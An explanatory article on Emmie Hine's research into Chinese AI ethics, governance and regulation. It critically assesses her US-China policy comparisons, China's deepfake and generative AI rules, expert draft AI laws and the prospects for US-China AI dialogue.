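# Emmie Hine on Chinese AI ethics, governance and regulation

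## Who Emmie Hine is and what her work draws on

Emmie Hine is a researcher who compares how governments set policy for artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly in China, the United States and the European Union. She reads Chinese, has worked as a software engineer, and has written many of her papers with Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who studies the ethics of digital technology. Their joint papers cover topics such as US and Chinese AI strategy, China's rules on deepfakes and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. As of 2026, she works at the Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit that promotes international cooperation on the most serious risks from AI.

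### Education and career

Hine graduated from Williams College in Massachusetts in June 2020 with a degree in computer science and Chinese. Her 2023 CV, the source for most of the early dates, also lists a summer at the Harvard Beijing Academy in 2017, a year at Oxford as a visiting undergraduate, and a research assistantship from September 2019 to July 2021. The assistantship was with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and she helped on projects at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

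In October 2020 Hine began a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, a university department that studies digital technology and society. Her thesis compared American and Chinese AI policy using quantitative and qualitative methods, and she briefed the British embassy in Beijing on China's AI governance. She finished in August 2021, then spent a year as a software developer at Ab Initio, a data management company near Boston. During that year Hine and Floridi (2022) published *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, a comparison of US and Chinese policy documents, many of which exist only in Chinese.

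She then earned a doctorate in law, science and technology from the University of Bologna and KU Leuven in Belgium, with a dissertation on how extended reality (virtual, augmented and mixed reality) affects fundamental rights. In 2023 she expected to finish in October 2025, and she had finished by 11 June 2026, when the online magazine ChinaFile last updated its biography of her. She was also a researcher at the Yale Digital Ethics Center and is still a policy fellow there. She presumably joined after writing her 2023 CV, which doesn't list Yale. ChinaFile also lists her as an affiliate of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance.

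Her profiles on the extended-reality forum Stereopsia, the law and policy site Just Security and the website of the think tank CEPA predate these changes and still list her as a doctoral candidate.

### The Safe AI Forum and the China AI Bulletin

The Safe AI Forum began in 2023 as a project financially sponsored by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), it had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board in a personal capacity. Its best-known activity is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where scientists from different countries discuss extreme risks from AI. The first three took place in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* also describes workshops, research on AI governance and advice to other non-profits.

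Much of this concerns China and the West. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a project listing from a training programme for AI safety researchers, includes work on possible agreements between the United States and China and on ways to verify that each side keeps to them. Hine's employer therefore has a position on whether the two countries can cooperate, which is one of the questions she studies. That position is a reason to read her current work with some care, but it cannot explain her early conclusions, since she and Floridi argued in 2022, a year before the Forum existed, that there was room for dialogue.

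Her regular writing there is the *China AI Bulletin*, a fortnightly newsletter. It covers five areas:

- new models from leading Chinese laboratories
- technical research on AI safety by Chinese scientists
- China's part in international AI governance
- domestic regulation and standards
- export controls and economic policy

The Safe AI Forum writes in *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* that it started the publication because the sources are in Chinese, many agencies regulate AI at once, and no single reader can keep up with the volume of papers, policies and standards. As a result, people who discuss international coordination often work from an incomplete or outdated picture of what Chinese institutions are doing. The contributors monitor government filings, standards publications, company releases and industry news directly. They write in their own names, and their views are not the Forum's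 official position.

### The Good AI Society

Hine's comparative papers share a central term, "Good AI Society", with the work of the rest of Floridi's group. It refers to a government's vision of a society improved by AI, as stated or implied in its policy documents. "Good" here means what that government considers good.

Hine and Floridi take the term from Corinne Cath and colleagues, who in 2018 examined early AI reports from the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They found plenty of attention to ethical, social and economic issues in the reports, but no long-term political vision and no clear account of what a good society with AI would look like. In *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (2021), Roberts, Cowls and colleagues re-examined the EU and the US to see whether this had changed. Hine was the third of seven authors.

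Roberts and colleagues compare governments by asking what each one's vision is and what it gives up by choosing it, how far it is living up to its stated aims, and what the differences between visions mean for cooperation. Most earlier comparisons of national AI strategies had looked instead at capacity, meaning investment, data, hardware and skilled workers. Those figures help show which country is ahead, but not what each government wants AI for or who is supposed to benefit.

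An obvious weakness of the method is that a strategy document may be rhetoric, since a ministry can endorse fairness or harmony without acting on either. Asking whether a government lives up to its stated aims guards against this, but that is the hardest of the three questions to answer because it requires evidence from outside the documents, such as budgets, enforcement and finished projects.

### Ethical pluralism

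Roberts and colleagues compare visions of a good society from a position they call ethical pluralism (elsewhere, value pluralism). They argue that many visions of a Good AI Society can be valid, but each must rest on values that people regard as desirable both nationally and internationally. They list democracy, justice, privacy, human rights and environmental protection as likely candidates, and accept that societies may interpret and rank these values differently. Their position lies between absolutism, the view that only one vision is valid whatever a country's history and culture, and extreme relativism, the view that no value is inherently good, so nobody can justifiably call one vision better than another.

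They compare countries' values to electrical plugs. The world has 15 types of domestic plug, but they share enough basic features that adapters work. Similarly, two countries can cooperate without holding identical values, provided their values have enough in common.

Privacy is one value that may vary. The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021), an outside comparison, explains that European AI guidelines aim to protect a person's data from both companies and the state. Chinese guidelines also use the word "privacy", but they restrict only companies and malicious actors within them, while the state keeps full access.

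Hine and Floridi make no allowance for cultural difference in judging China's treatment of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang whom the authorities have profiled and detained with the help of AI. Chinese ethical principles for AI call for it to serve human civilisation, and Hine and Floridi respond in their 2022 paper that "ethnicity-based oppression does not serve humanity and must be condemned".

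The two examples are connected, because a state can profile an ethnic group by machine only if it can collect and combine data about the group's members, and a narrower idea of privacy allows that kind of access. So a pluralist needs a way to distinguish a different reading of privacy from an abuse. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism alone does not supply one. They add a second step, in which they try to understand each vision on its own terms and then judge it by moral reasoning from their own ethical perspectives. This is candid, but it makes the verdicts in these papers only as strong as the arguments for them. A reader who starts from different moral premises may accept the description of a policy but reject the judgement on it.

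### How China makes AI policy

In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI describes Chinese AI policy as layers that range from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Different bodies are responsible for different layers. Outside accounts, by contrast, often treat the policy as a single programme directed from Beijing.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's chief administrative body, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It aimed for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan (about 21 billion dollars) by 2020, more than 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The council also planned to write ethical standards for AI into law by 2025. Floridi's group studied the plan before Hine joined its work on China. The resulting paper, *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence*,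 by Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, describes the plan as a "wish list" with strong incentives attached. The central government names what it wants, and companies and local governments choose which items to pursue.

Hine and Floridi explain this division of labour using the political scientist Kenneth Lieberthal's model of fragmented authoritarianism. The centre sets overall goals, central agencies share power among themselves, and local governments carry out the plans. Local leaders have good reason to take part because they serve short terms and win promotion largely on economic results. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund around the time the national plan came out.

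The arrangement lets the central government watch many local experiments and adopt the ones that work, but it also produces waste. Roberts and colleagues note that local politicians expect Beijing to rescue failed projects and so manage their budgets poorly. Hine and Floridi cite a calculation by the scholar Jinghan Zeng that provincial and city targets for 2020 added up to more than double the national target of 150 billion yuan. One estimate put the size of the core industry in 2019 at 57 billion yuan.

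The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, is the lead author of the main binding rules on AI services. They cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the legal term for generating or altering text, images, audio or video by algorithm) and generative AI services for the public, which have been subject to Interim Measures since 15 August 2023. The 2021 draft of the recommendation rules barred companies from using algorithms to upset social order and from encouraging addiction or extravagant spending. Both prohibitions fit a recurring aim of Chinese technology policy, social stability, by which the government means preventing social and political disruption.

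Technical standards fill in detail that the rules leave out. They are often voluntary, but they show companies what officials regard as good practice. Concordia AI tracks these documents in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Issue #23 reports guidelines from a standards body on how to respond to AI emergencies, with only a brief reference to the risks of the most advanced models. Later issues record that the standards committee TC260 had reached version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework by September 2026.

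In ChinaFile's written discussion *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), in which Hine took part, another contributor counts dozens of binding and non-binding Chinese documents on generative AI.

China still has no single law on AI. The legislature has added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in it. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told reporters that the government would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law. Wang also promised faster work on narrower rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, which suggests that the general law would supplement the narrower rules, not replace them. The business news outlet Caixin confirmed in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China will speed up basic and comprehensive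 AI legislation") that China had no single national AI law at that date.

Three days later the standing committee of the national legislature ended its session. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws the committee adopted, none of which deals with AI. The committee did ratify an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Meanwhile, Chinese legal scholars have been writing expert draft laws, which have no legal force but may inform official legislation. Hine has analysed several of these drafts.

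Her work on all these governments uses three kinds of evidence: statistical analysis and close reading of policy documents, analysis of Chinese rules and draft laws, and comparison of governments' stated aims with their results. Policy documents can show what a government chooses to emphasise, and legal texts can show what it requires or might require. Only the comparisons can show whether any of this happened, and they are the least common of the three.

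## What US and Chinese policy documents show, and the case for cooperation

In their 2022 paper, Hine and Floridi asked how American and Chinese AI policies differ, and why. They looked for differences by counting words in 48 documents and then reading them closely, and they used religion and philosophy to explain what they found. They built on this explanation to argue that the two countries could cooperate.

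### The sample and the methods

Of the 16 American documents, three come from the last months of Barack Obama's presidency and ten from Donald Trump's first term. Two more are the 2021 final report and its summary from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Only one, the Advancing American AI Act, dates entirely from Joe Biden's presidency.

The four national Chinese documents are the 2017 development plan, the Three-Year Action Plan to implement it, a white paper on technical standards and excerpts from the 2021 Five-Year Plan. The remaining 28 come from provinces, autonomous regions and cities. Hine and Floridi searched Google for the provincial plans and found most of the lower-level ones by chance, so the local documents are not a random sample.

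Their main tool was tf-idf, a score that is high when a word is frequent in one document and rare in the rest of the collection. The textbook formula is:

tf-idf = (uses of the word ÷ words in the document) × ln(documents in the collection ÷ documents containing the word)

In an invented example, a 1,000-word plan is one of four documents in a collection. It uses "technology" 30 times and "robot" 10 times. Three of the four documents contain "technology", so it scores 0.03 × ln(4/3), or about 0.009. Only this plan contains "robot", so it scores 0.01 × ln 4, or about 0.014, and ranks higher though it is used a third as often. A word that occurs in all four documents scores zero. Hine and Floridi listed the 20 highest-scoring terms in each document.

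They also used Google's language software to score how positive or negative each document was and how much emotion it contained. To track change between American administrations, they compared each term's share of all words using a z-test, which divides the gap between two shares by the variation expected from chance. They also compared the local Chinese plans with the national Action Plan and flagged a passage if at least 70% of its characters matched.

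### How far the numbers go

The American top-20 lists contained 206 distinct terms, or 12.9 per document. The Chinese national lists contained 53, or 13.25 per document. Seven words appeared in at least 75% of the Chinese documents, but no word appeared in that share of the American ones. Hine and Floridi concluded that the American documents had a broader focus and the Chinese documents had a more consistent one.

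The two averages are not directly comparable, because the number of distinct terms per document tends to fall as a collection grows and new documents repeat more terms from earlier ones. A similar average across four times as many documents therefore suggests that the American texts are more varied, which supports the paper's conclusion.

The 75% comparison is much less convincing. A word has to appear in three of the four Chinese lists, but in 12 of the 16 American ones. If a word had a 40% chance of making any one list, independently of the others, it would pass about 18% of the time in the Chinese set and 0.5% in the American one. Tf-idf also gives lower scores to words that many documents share, and Hine and Floridi give neither their exact formula nor the baseline collection for each language. In addition, one of the Chinese documents is the plan for carrying out another, while the American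 set mixes executive orders, bills and a Pentagon strategy.

The z-tests found that two Trump-era documents used "American", "leadership" and "partnerships" significantly more than the Obama research plan they built on. Two congressional documents from the Trump years had more ethical vocabulary and less of this rhetoric than the president's 2019 executive order on AI. However, the word list has about 95 entries, so at the usual 5% threshold nearly five would look significant by chance in any one comparison, and Hine and Floridi mention no correction for multiple comparisons. Their close reading found the same shift and is better evidence for it.

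The sentiment scores are even weaker evidence, because the study includes no check that the software treats the two languages alike. The software rated the Chinese national documents as largely positive and the American ones as more balanced and more emotional, but the positive tone may just be how Chinese officials write plans.

The American security commission's full report mentions China 205 times. Of the four national Chinese documents, only the standards white paper mentions America. It does so eight times, usually alongside the EU or Japan. The only American references in the local Chinese plans are to a medical centre in Cleveland and Utah State University.

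But the commission's job was national security, and the Chinese plans are largely civilian. The sample has a Pentagon strategy but no Chinese military document. The reports also differ enormously in length. As a share of all words, China makes up 0.081% of the commission's report and America 0.025% of the white paper, a ratio of about three to one. In Obama's report on AI and the economy, China's share is 0.013%, lower than America's share of the Chinese white paper. The counts are therefore better evidence about security officials than about American policymakers in general.

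The software found 544 matches of at least four characters between the local plans and the Action Plan. Of these, 126 were just "by 2020". Hine and Floridi call the other 418, about 15 per local plan, substantial. A match could be as short as the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", which has four characters, but some officials had copied whole passages. The Shenzhen and Nansha plans share a section on healthcare research with the national plan, and the Guangzhou and Hubei plans share one on industrial ecosystems. Hine and Floridi wonder whether some local governments wrote plans merely to show loyalty to the Party. That is possible, but a local government that fully meant to carry out a national plan might copy its wording too.

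Results would be a better test, but the evidence on them is limited. Hunan appears to have reached its target of a 10-billion-yuan AI industry a year early. Heilongjiang, a poorer province, was probably not on track to reach its target of 5 billion. Guangdong planned in 2018 to develop medical imaging with the technology company Tencent, and Hine and Floridi count a cancer diagnosis tool as a success, but their source for the tool dates from 2017, before the plan.

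### The American and Chinese visions

Hine and Floridi use these documents to describe each government's Good AI Society. Obama's advisers wanted a more diverse workforce to develop AI. They expected private companies to lead and the government to support research that the market would neglect. Their reports came out in late 2016, which left little time to act on them.

Trump's officials did almost nothing about AI for two years because they believed the industry would do best without interference. In 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis warned Trump that the country was not keeping pace with China. Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, though Hine and Floridi do not claim that the warning caused it. The order introduced the idea of AI with "American values", whose meaning kept shifting. A White House website listed privacy among these values, while the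 order seemed to treat privacy as separate. Hine and Floridi call the phrase a nationalistic rallying cry against China.

Under Biden, officials kept many of Trump's export bans, imposed sanctions on seven Chinese supercomputing companies and revived Obama's interest in diversity. They also published a definition of American values on a government website. Most of the evidence for this period comes from websites, bills and news reports from 2021, which are outside the statistical sample. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) finds that American leaders still cannot agree on how to make AI advance American values.

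The Chinese government wants both innovation and social stability. Its 2017 plan calls for "disruptive breakthroughs", but Hine and Floridi point out that steam power, electricity and digital technology all brought political upheaval. The Five-Year Plan addresses this tension with an older economic policy slogan, *wen zhong qiu jin*, which they translate as "within stability, seek progress". In their reading, the central government is trying to permit an acceptable amount of chaos.

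They doubted that China could pay for its ambitions. By 2019, investment in private Chinese AI companies had fallen nearly to its 2015 level, and 336 start-ups closed that year. Later events have weakened this doubt. Singer and Sheehan (2025) recount in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that DeepSeek, a small company connected to a hedge fund, released a model at the global frontier in early 2025. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the same quarter, so funding totals were a poor guide to what Chinese companies could build.

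### Culture or confidence

Hine and Floridi trace the American approach to two ideas. One is the Protestant Ethic, the sociologist Max Weber's name for a religious duty to work hard, which survived as a secular respect for individual effort and success. This would explain the trust in free markets. The other is the "technological sublime", a term they take from the scholar David Nye for pride in great machines as proof of national greatness, which would explain the insistence that America must lead.

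Hine and Floridi use Confucianism to interpret China's approach. In Confucianism, a ruler sets out a vision of harmony and others work to follow it, much as a father traditionally governs a family. Harmony here means continuously balancing competing claims. They see this in the draft rules on recommendation algorithms, which they call paternalistic, and in surveillance systems designed to catch more suspects even if that means more false alarms. Both put society ahead of the individual.

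This explanation is hard to test. China's pursuit of world leadership in AI does not fit an inward-looking philosophy, and Hine and Floridi respond, surely correctly, that the present government is not purely Confucian. But if policies that fit the explanation count as Confucian and the rest count as departures, no policy could prove it wrong.

Old traditions also cannot explain quick changes in policy. American policy changed with each president while the Protestant Ethic stayed the same. Hine and Floridi did not look for changes in Chinese policy, because the same party had remained in power throughout.

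Singer and Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found large swings in policy under one party. China's leaders loosen control for the sake of growth when they think their technology is behind, and tighten it when they feel strong.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese technology | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
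| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US in key areas, or ahead | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022 | Looser regulation |
| From early 2025 | Confident, after DeepSeek's success | Weak | Signs of tighter control |

Both theories explain the draft algorithm rules of August 2021, one as Confucian paternalism and Singer and Sheehan's as a product of technological confidence. Only Singer and Sheehan's theory explains why regulators eased off after ChatGPT appeared.

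This explanation has problems too. It rests on only four periods, and Singer and Sheehan drew the boundaries knowing what had happened. ChatGPT's release also coincided with a severe economic slump, so either could have caused the loosening of regulation. In the first period, growth was steady and regulation was still light, which is slight evidence for technology over the economy as the cause. By October 2026 China had also introduced new export controls on AI, which a Concordia AI briefing covered, and a government confident in its technology might well want to guard it.

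A ruling party that wants to stay in power has reason to value stability with or without Confucian influence, though culture may still influence what Chinese leaders mean by order. Hine and Floridi themselves attribute mass surveillance more to autocratic rule than to philosophy.

The American half of their explanation also has a more mundane alternative, which is commercial interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes much of the race rhetoric to technology companies, which have promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Companies can cite a foreign threat when they argue for less regulation.

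### The argument for cooperation

Hine and Floridi's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Both governments want AI to benefit their people.
2. Conflict, at home or abroad, would defeat that aim.
3. Avoiding conflict at home means counting everyone as part of "the people". Avoiding it abroad means sharing the benefits of AI, because a country that hoards them will provoke others.
4. AI needs diverse contributions to work for everyone, so no country can develop it alone.
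5. Even a government that cares only about its own society therefore has reason to cooperate.

They find support for cooperation in both American and Chinese traditions. Americans built railways and telephones at home, and the United States gained when other countries adopted them. The Confucian philosopher Mencius taught that people may replace a ruler who endangers the stability of society. Confucius taught that a noble person can live in harmony with others without following the crowd. A Chinese government that took these teachings seriously would tolerate dissent.

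Hine and Floridi condemn the Chinese government's treatment of the Uighurs. They also argue that its promise of AI for humanity makes sense only if "humanity" means people who support the Communist Party, or if all humanity already shares one set of values. They still oppose making agreement on such matters a condition for talks, because if the United States refused to engage with China over social scoring, for example, it would have no chance of changing anything.

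The first step is the weakest, because Hine and Floridi concede at the end that much of the obstacle to cooperation is leaders' desire to keep power and dominate abroad. If so, benefiting the people is only one aim among several, and a government might accept some conflict to stay ahead. They also hope that AI will bring enough prosperity to make old ideas of geopolitical influence obsolete, but so far it has given the two countries new things to compete for, such as advanced chips.

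Policy statements are also an uncertain guide to how much the two sides have in common. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues consider cooperation between the two crucial to effective global governance. Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, now Hine's employer. By contrast, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes American and Chinese disagreement over the role of the United Nations and the values that any rules should reflect.

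### From shared values to shared supply chains

By 2025 Hine had found a more practical reason for the two governments to deal with each other. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, she compares the AI action plans that both governments published that July. The American plan opens with Trump's demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", though it has only three substantive references to China. The Chinese plan calls for global governance through the UN and help for developing countries. *The AI Action Plans*, an article on Just Security, plays down the contrast, arguing that despite their rhetoric both governments want to spread AI widely and manage its risks.

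Hine puts more weight on supply chains. By her figures, China mines about 70% of the world's rare earth minerals and processes 90%, while the American company Nvidia has 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train AI. Because each country could hurt the other by restricting exports, they made a deal shortly before the American plan came out. Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, and China eased limits on rare earth exports.

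Hine still mentions philosophy as a possible source of common ground, but she is less hopeful than she was in 2022. She expects geopolitics to prevent harmonious global governance and doubts that the Trump administration will agree to substantive global talks.

Events have mostly supported her view. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the administration has rolled back American work on AI governance and accepted more commercial dealings with Chinese AI companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries moving further apart at the global level. Bilateral talks, however, have gone better than her commentary suggested they would.

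### The talks of 2024 and 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer and Sheehan report that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign affairs specialists with other priorities, and that the talks stalled. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the Chinese side objected strongly to American controls on AI chips and seemed to treat the meeting as a way to steady the wider relationship.

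That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, takes this modest agreement as a starting point for further cooperation.

Formal discussion of AI risks then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. AI Safety in China noted that the Chinese announcement left the dialogue's scope open. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American delegation at talks in September, and that China wanted the talks to be technical, not political. If the report was right, China's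 position had changed since Geneva.

In mid-October, after Xi's planned visit to the United States in late September, Concordia AI was still discussing what would come next for the talks. According to Bessent, the two governments resumed talks because of a danger that threatens them both. That supports Hine's practical case for engagement better than her philosophical one, since neither government had to accept the other's idea of a good society.

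### The sceptics' case

Thorbecke (2026) observes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that many people in the West assume cooperation with Beijing on the most serious AI risks is impossible. Some suspect, more specifically, that China uses governance diplomacy to gain influence. It offers developing countries help with AI and wants the rules made at the UN, where those countries have votes. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which DigiChina's *Forum* describes as a crucial venue for China to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

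The Digital Silk Road, the technology side of China's Belt and Road programme of overseas investment, strengthens the suspicion. CSIS's *Techno-Authoritarianism* surveys the competition over wireless networks, smart cities, internet cables and satellites, and warns of digital dependency. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that defends free expression, studies the Digital Silk Road as a platform for spreading China's model of digital governance. A government that relies on Chinese networks and training may find it easier to adopt Chinese surveillance methods and harder to oppose China in negotiations over rules.

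Hine reads China's language of cooperation as partly sincere and partly diplomatic strategy. She notes that the "global community" China claims to serve still leaves out the Uighurs.

Chinese critics accuse Washington of much the same thing. One commentator told Asia Times in July 2026 that the United States would concede nothing on export controls and was using the talks to promote global rules that suited its own interests.

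The two governments could still reach an agreement even if both accusations are true, since states often sign deals for selfish reasons. Their disagreement about what makes the talks possible is a harder problem. Domino Theory reports that Bessent believes China is willing to discuss safety because America is ahead. Washington has kept its controls on the most advanced chips. These controls help preserve that lead, but they are also what China most wants removed.

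## Her reading of China's deepfake rules, generative AI rules and draft laws

Social stability is a recurring aim in China's plans and slogans for AI. In their three-page commentary *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, Hine and Floridi (2022) looked for the same aim in the draft legal provisions on deep synthesis that the CAC published in January 2022.

### Deepfakes and "dispelling rumors"

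Under the draft, platforms would have to:

- verify users' real identities, which lets officials trace a fake video to a person
- label synthetic content so that viewers can recognise it
- manage their training data, with particular care over faces and voices
- set up a way of "dispelling rumors" when users spread false synthetic content

Hine and Floridi argue that these duties would make platforms more responsible for social stability and could reduce online freedom. In their view, the draft shows that the Communist Party is ready to protect itself against the particular threats that new technologies pose. They also note that China was moving ahead of the EU and the US.

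Some of the duties support this argument better than others. Labels and data controls protect ordinary people from fraud and impersonation, and a democracy might adopt them for that reason alone. Identity checks and rumour control are more worrying. A platform has to decide what counts as a rumour, and it will probably remove too much if officials can punish it for leaving up a false video but nobody punishes it for removing a satirical one. Quartz expected the final rules to end deepfakes of Xi Jinping as Winnie-the-Pooh.

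Those rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and kept all four duties. They also forbid making a deepfake of someone without consent, as The Diplomat (2023) reported. *China's New Law Limits AI-Generated Media*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the banned outputs, including anything that disturbs economic or social order or harms China's image. The ban on harming China's image is hard to explain as consumer protection, which strengthens Hine and Floridi's case.

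When it explained the rules, the CAC itself cited social stability, along with fraud, national security and people's rights. In a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan calls information control a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, but he finds many other notable provisions in them. "A tool for social stability" therefore describes one main purpose of the deepfake rules but leaves out others.

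Officials have since developed the labelling duty more than any other. Separate labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels and hidden, machine-readable marks in the file, and a technical standard sets out the procedures. In April 2026 the CAC published draft rules on digital avatars. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the draft covers services offered to the public and requires providers to protect personal information.

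### The Interim Measures: softer text, same direction?

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and issued the final Interim Measures with six other agencies that July. Huw Roberts and Hine discussed the changes in a September 2023 commentary for East Asia Forum, which Asia Times republished. Sun and Zeng compared the two texts in more detail in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

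| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Providers must keep it from recurring, within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it |
| Scope | "The public", with no clear limits | Exempts organisations that do not offer services to the public in China |
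| Stated principle | No clause giving development and security equal weight | Equal weight for development and security |
| Penalties in the text | Suspension, termination or fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |
| Profiling users from their input | Banned | No ban |

Roberts and Hine stress the first four changes. They agree that the final text is much weaker, but call this a "red herring" for predicting Chinese policy. They argue that draft rules often change after consultation. For example, the 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms lost its explicit protections against discrimination. They also distinguish AI regulation from the "tech crackdown" that began in late 2020. The crackdown was largely reactive and seemed to be over, whereas the government had wanted robust AI rules for much longer. They concluded that a significant change of approach was unlikely.

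Sun and Zeng's comparison partly supports them, because the final text is stricter in places. It gives users their own duties, including upholding "Core Socialist Values", and it lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Sun and Zeng also read it as letting inspectors demand the actual training data and algorithms, rather than the descriptions called for in the draft.

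In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the Interim Measures give the Chinese public little protection, and that they matter for the information they convey to the AI industry and the coordination they make possible. Roberts and Hine, by contrast, call such regulation essential for reducing harm to individuals. The table supports Zhang on this point, because the ban on profiling protected individuals but was dropped, while the duty to remove illegal content was kept.

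The commentary's forecast has been fairly accurate. The government has kept issuing rules and softening them between draft and final text. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the final regulation on AI companions, issued in April 2026. The draft required a human to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal, but the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures". However, it bans virtual partners for minors outright.

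However, the looser period that Singer and Sheehan identify covers roughly the 16 months after the commentary appeared. Roberts and Hine gave no time limit and did not define a "significant" change, so this period does not necessarily disprove their forecast either. They also cited early work on a comprehensive AI law as evidence of continued tightening, but three years later China still has no such law.

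### Silicon Valley and Shenzhen

Hine compared these rules with American policy in *Governing Silicon Valley and Shenzhen*, which appeared as a three-page conference abstract (Hine, 2023) and a 29-page journal article (Hine, 2024). In the article, she uses ideas from the philosophy of technology to explain why the two countries govern AI differently. She finds that the United States, after years of leaving companies to regulate themselves, was slowly moving towards concrete legislation, while China was centralising both development and regulation.

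The American half has held up poorly at the federal level. Another contributor to the ChinaFile discussion recounts that the Trump administration came into office in 2025 apparently opposed to restrictions on leading AI laboratories. By June 2026 it had issued an executive order providing for 30 days of voluntary oversight before a model's release. States have done more. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reports in its July AI bulletin that the governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law.

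Hine's term "centralising" also needs qualifying when applied to China. Sun and Zeng found that the final Interim Measures gave the CAC a less prominent role than the draft did, and they attribute several changes to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime. In *State, society, and market*, Chen and Xu use case studies of content regulation and the protection of minors to challenge the view that Chinese AI governance is monolithic and driven by the state. Hine's description holds if it means that national agencies now make more of the decisions, but not if it means that one regulator is in charge.

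Hine expected tensions between the United States and China, and an American-led coalition for AI with "democratic values", to make cooperation harder. She still argues that a human rights framework open to different values could accommodate both systems. China's deepfake rules are a difficult case for that argument. International human rights law lets governments restrict speech to protect public order, but only where the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A labelling duty could pass that test fairly easily, but a ban on content that harms China's image probably could not. A framework loose enough to allow such a ban would do little to constrain governments.

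### Three draft laws

By June 2026 Hine had turned from the rules in force to a possible future law. Her contribution to ChinaFile argues that Western coverage often overlooks the expert draft laws, and it compares three of them:

- the Scholars' Suggestion Draft from the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), first circulated in March 2024
- the Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which reached version 3.0 in March 2025
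- the Basic AI Law from Nanjing University, released in April 2026

| Question | CUPL | MAIL | Nanjing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for harm? | Foundation-model providers share full liability if they knew or should have known of misuse, with open-source exemptions | Providers must disprove fault, and developers answer for specific failures such as inadequate safety testing | Everyone involved pays according to fault, control and contribution |
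| Can AI train on copyrighted works without permission? | Yes, if the developer obtained them legally and does not unreasonably harm the owners | Yes, with payment and a right to opt out, but open-source developers pay nothing | Hine gives no position |
| What protects whistleblowers? | No clause in the 2024 text | A penalty of at least 12 months' wages for retaliation | Hine gives no position |
| What rules apply to AI agents? | Agents must keep personal information on the device (2025 recommendations) | Providers must let users withdraw authorisation and stop the agent, and users must exercise reasonable control | Hine gives no position |

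Hine says that the three drafts address all four questions, but she reports the Nanjing draft's answer only on liability. The gaps may reflect how that draft was written. According to AI Safety in China, it is 13 pages long, while the others are about 30 pages each, because its drafters deliberately left the detail to later regulations.

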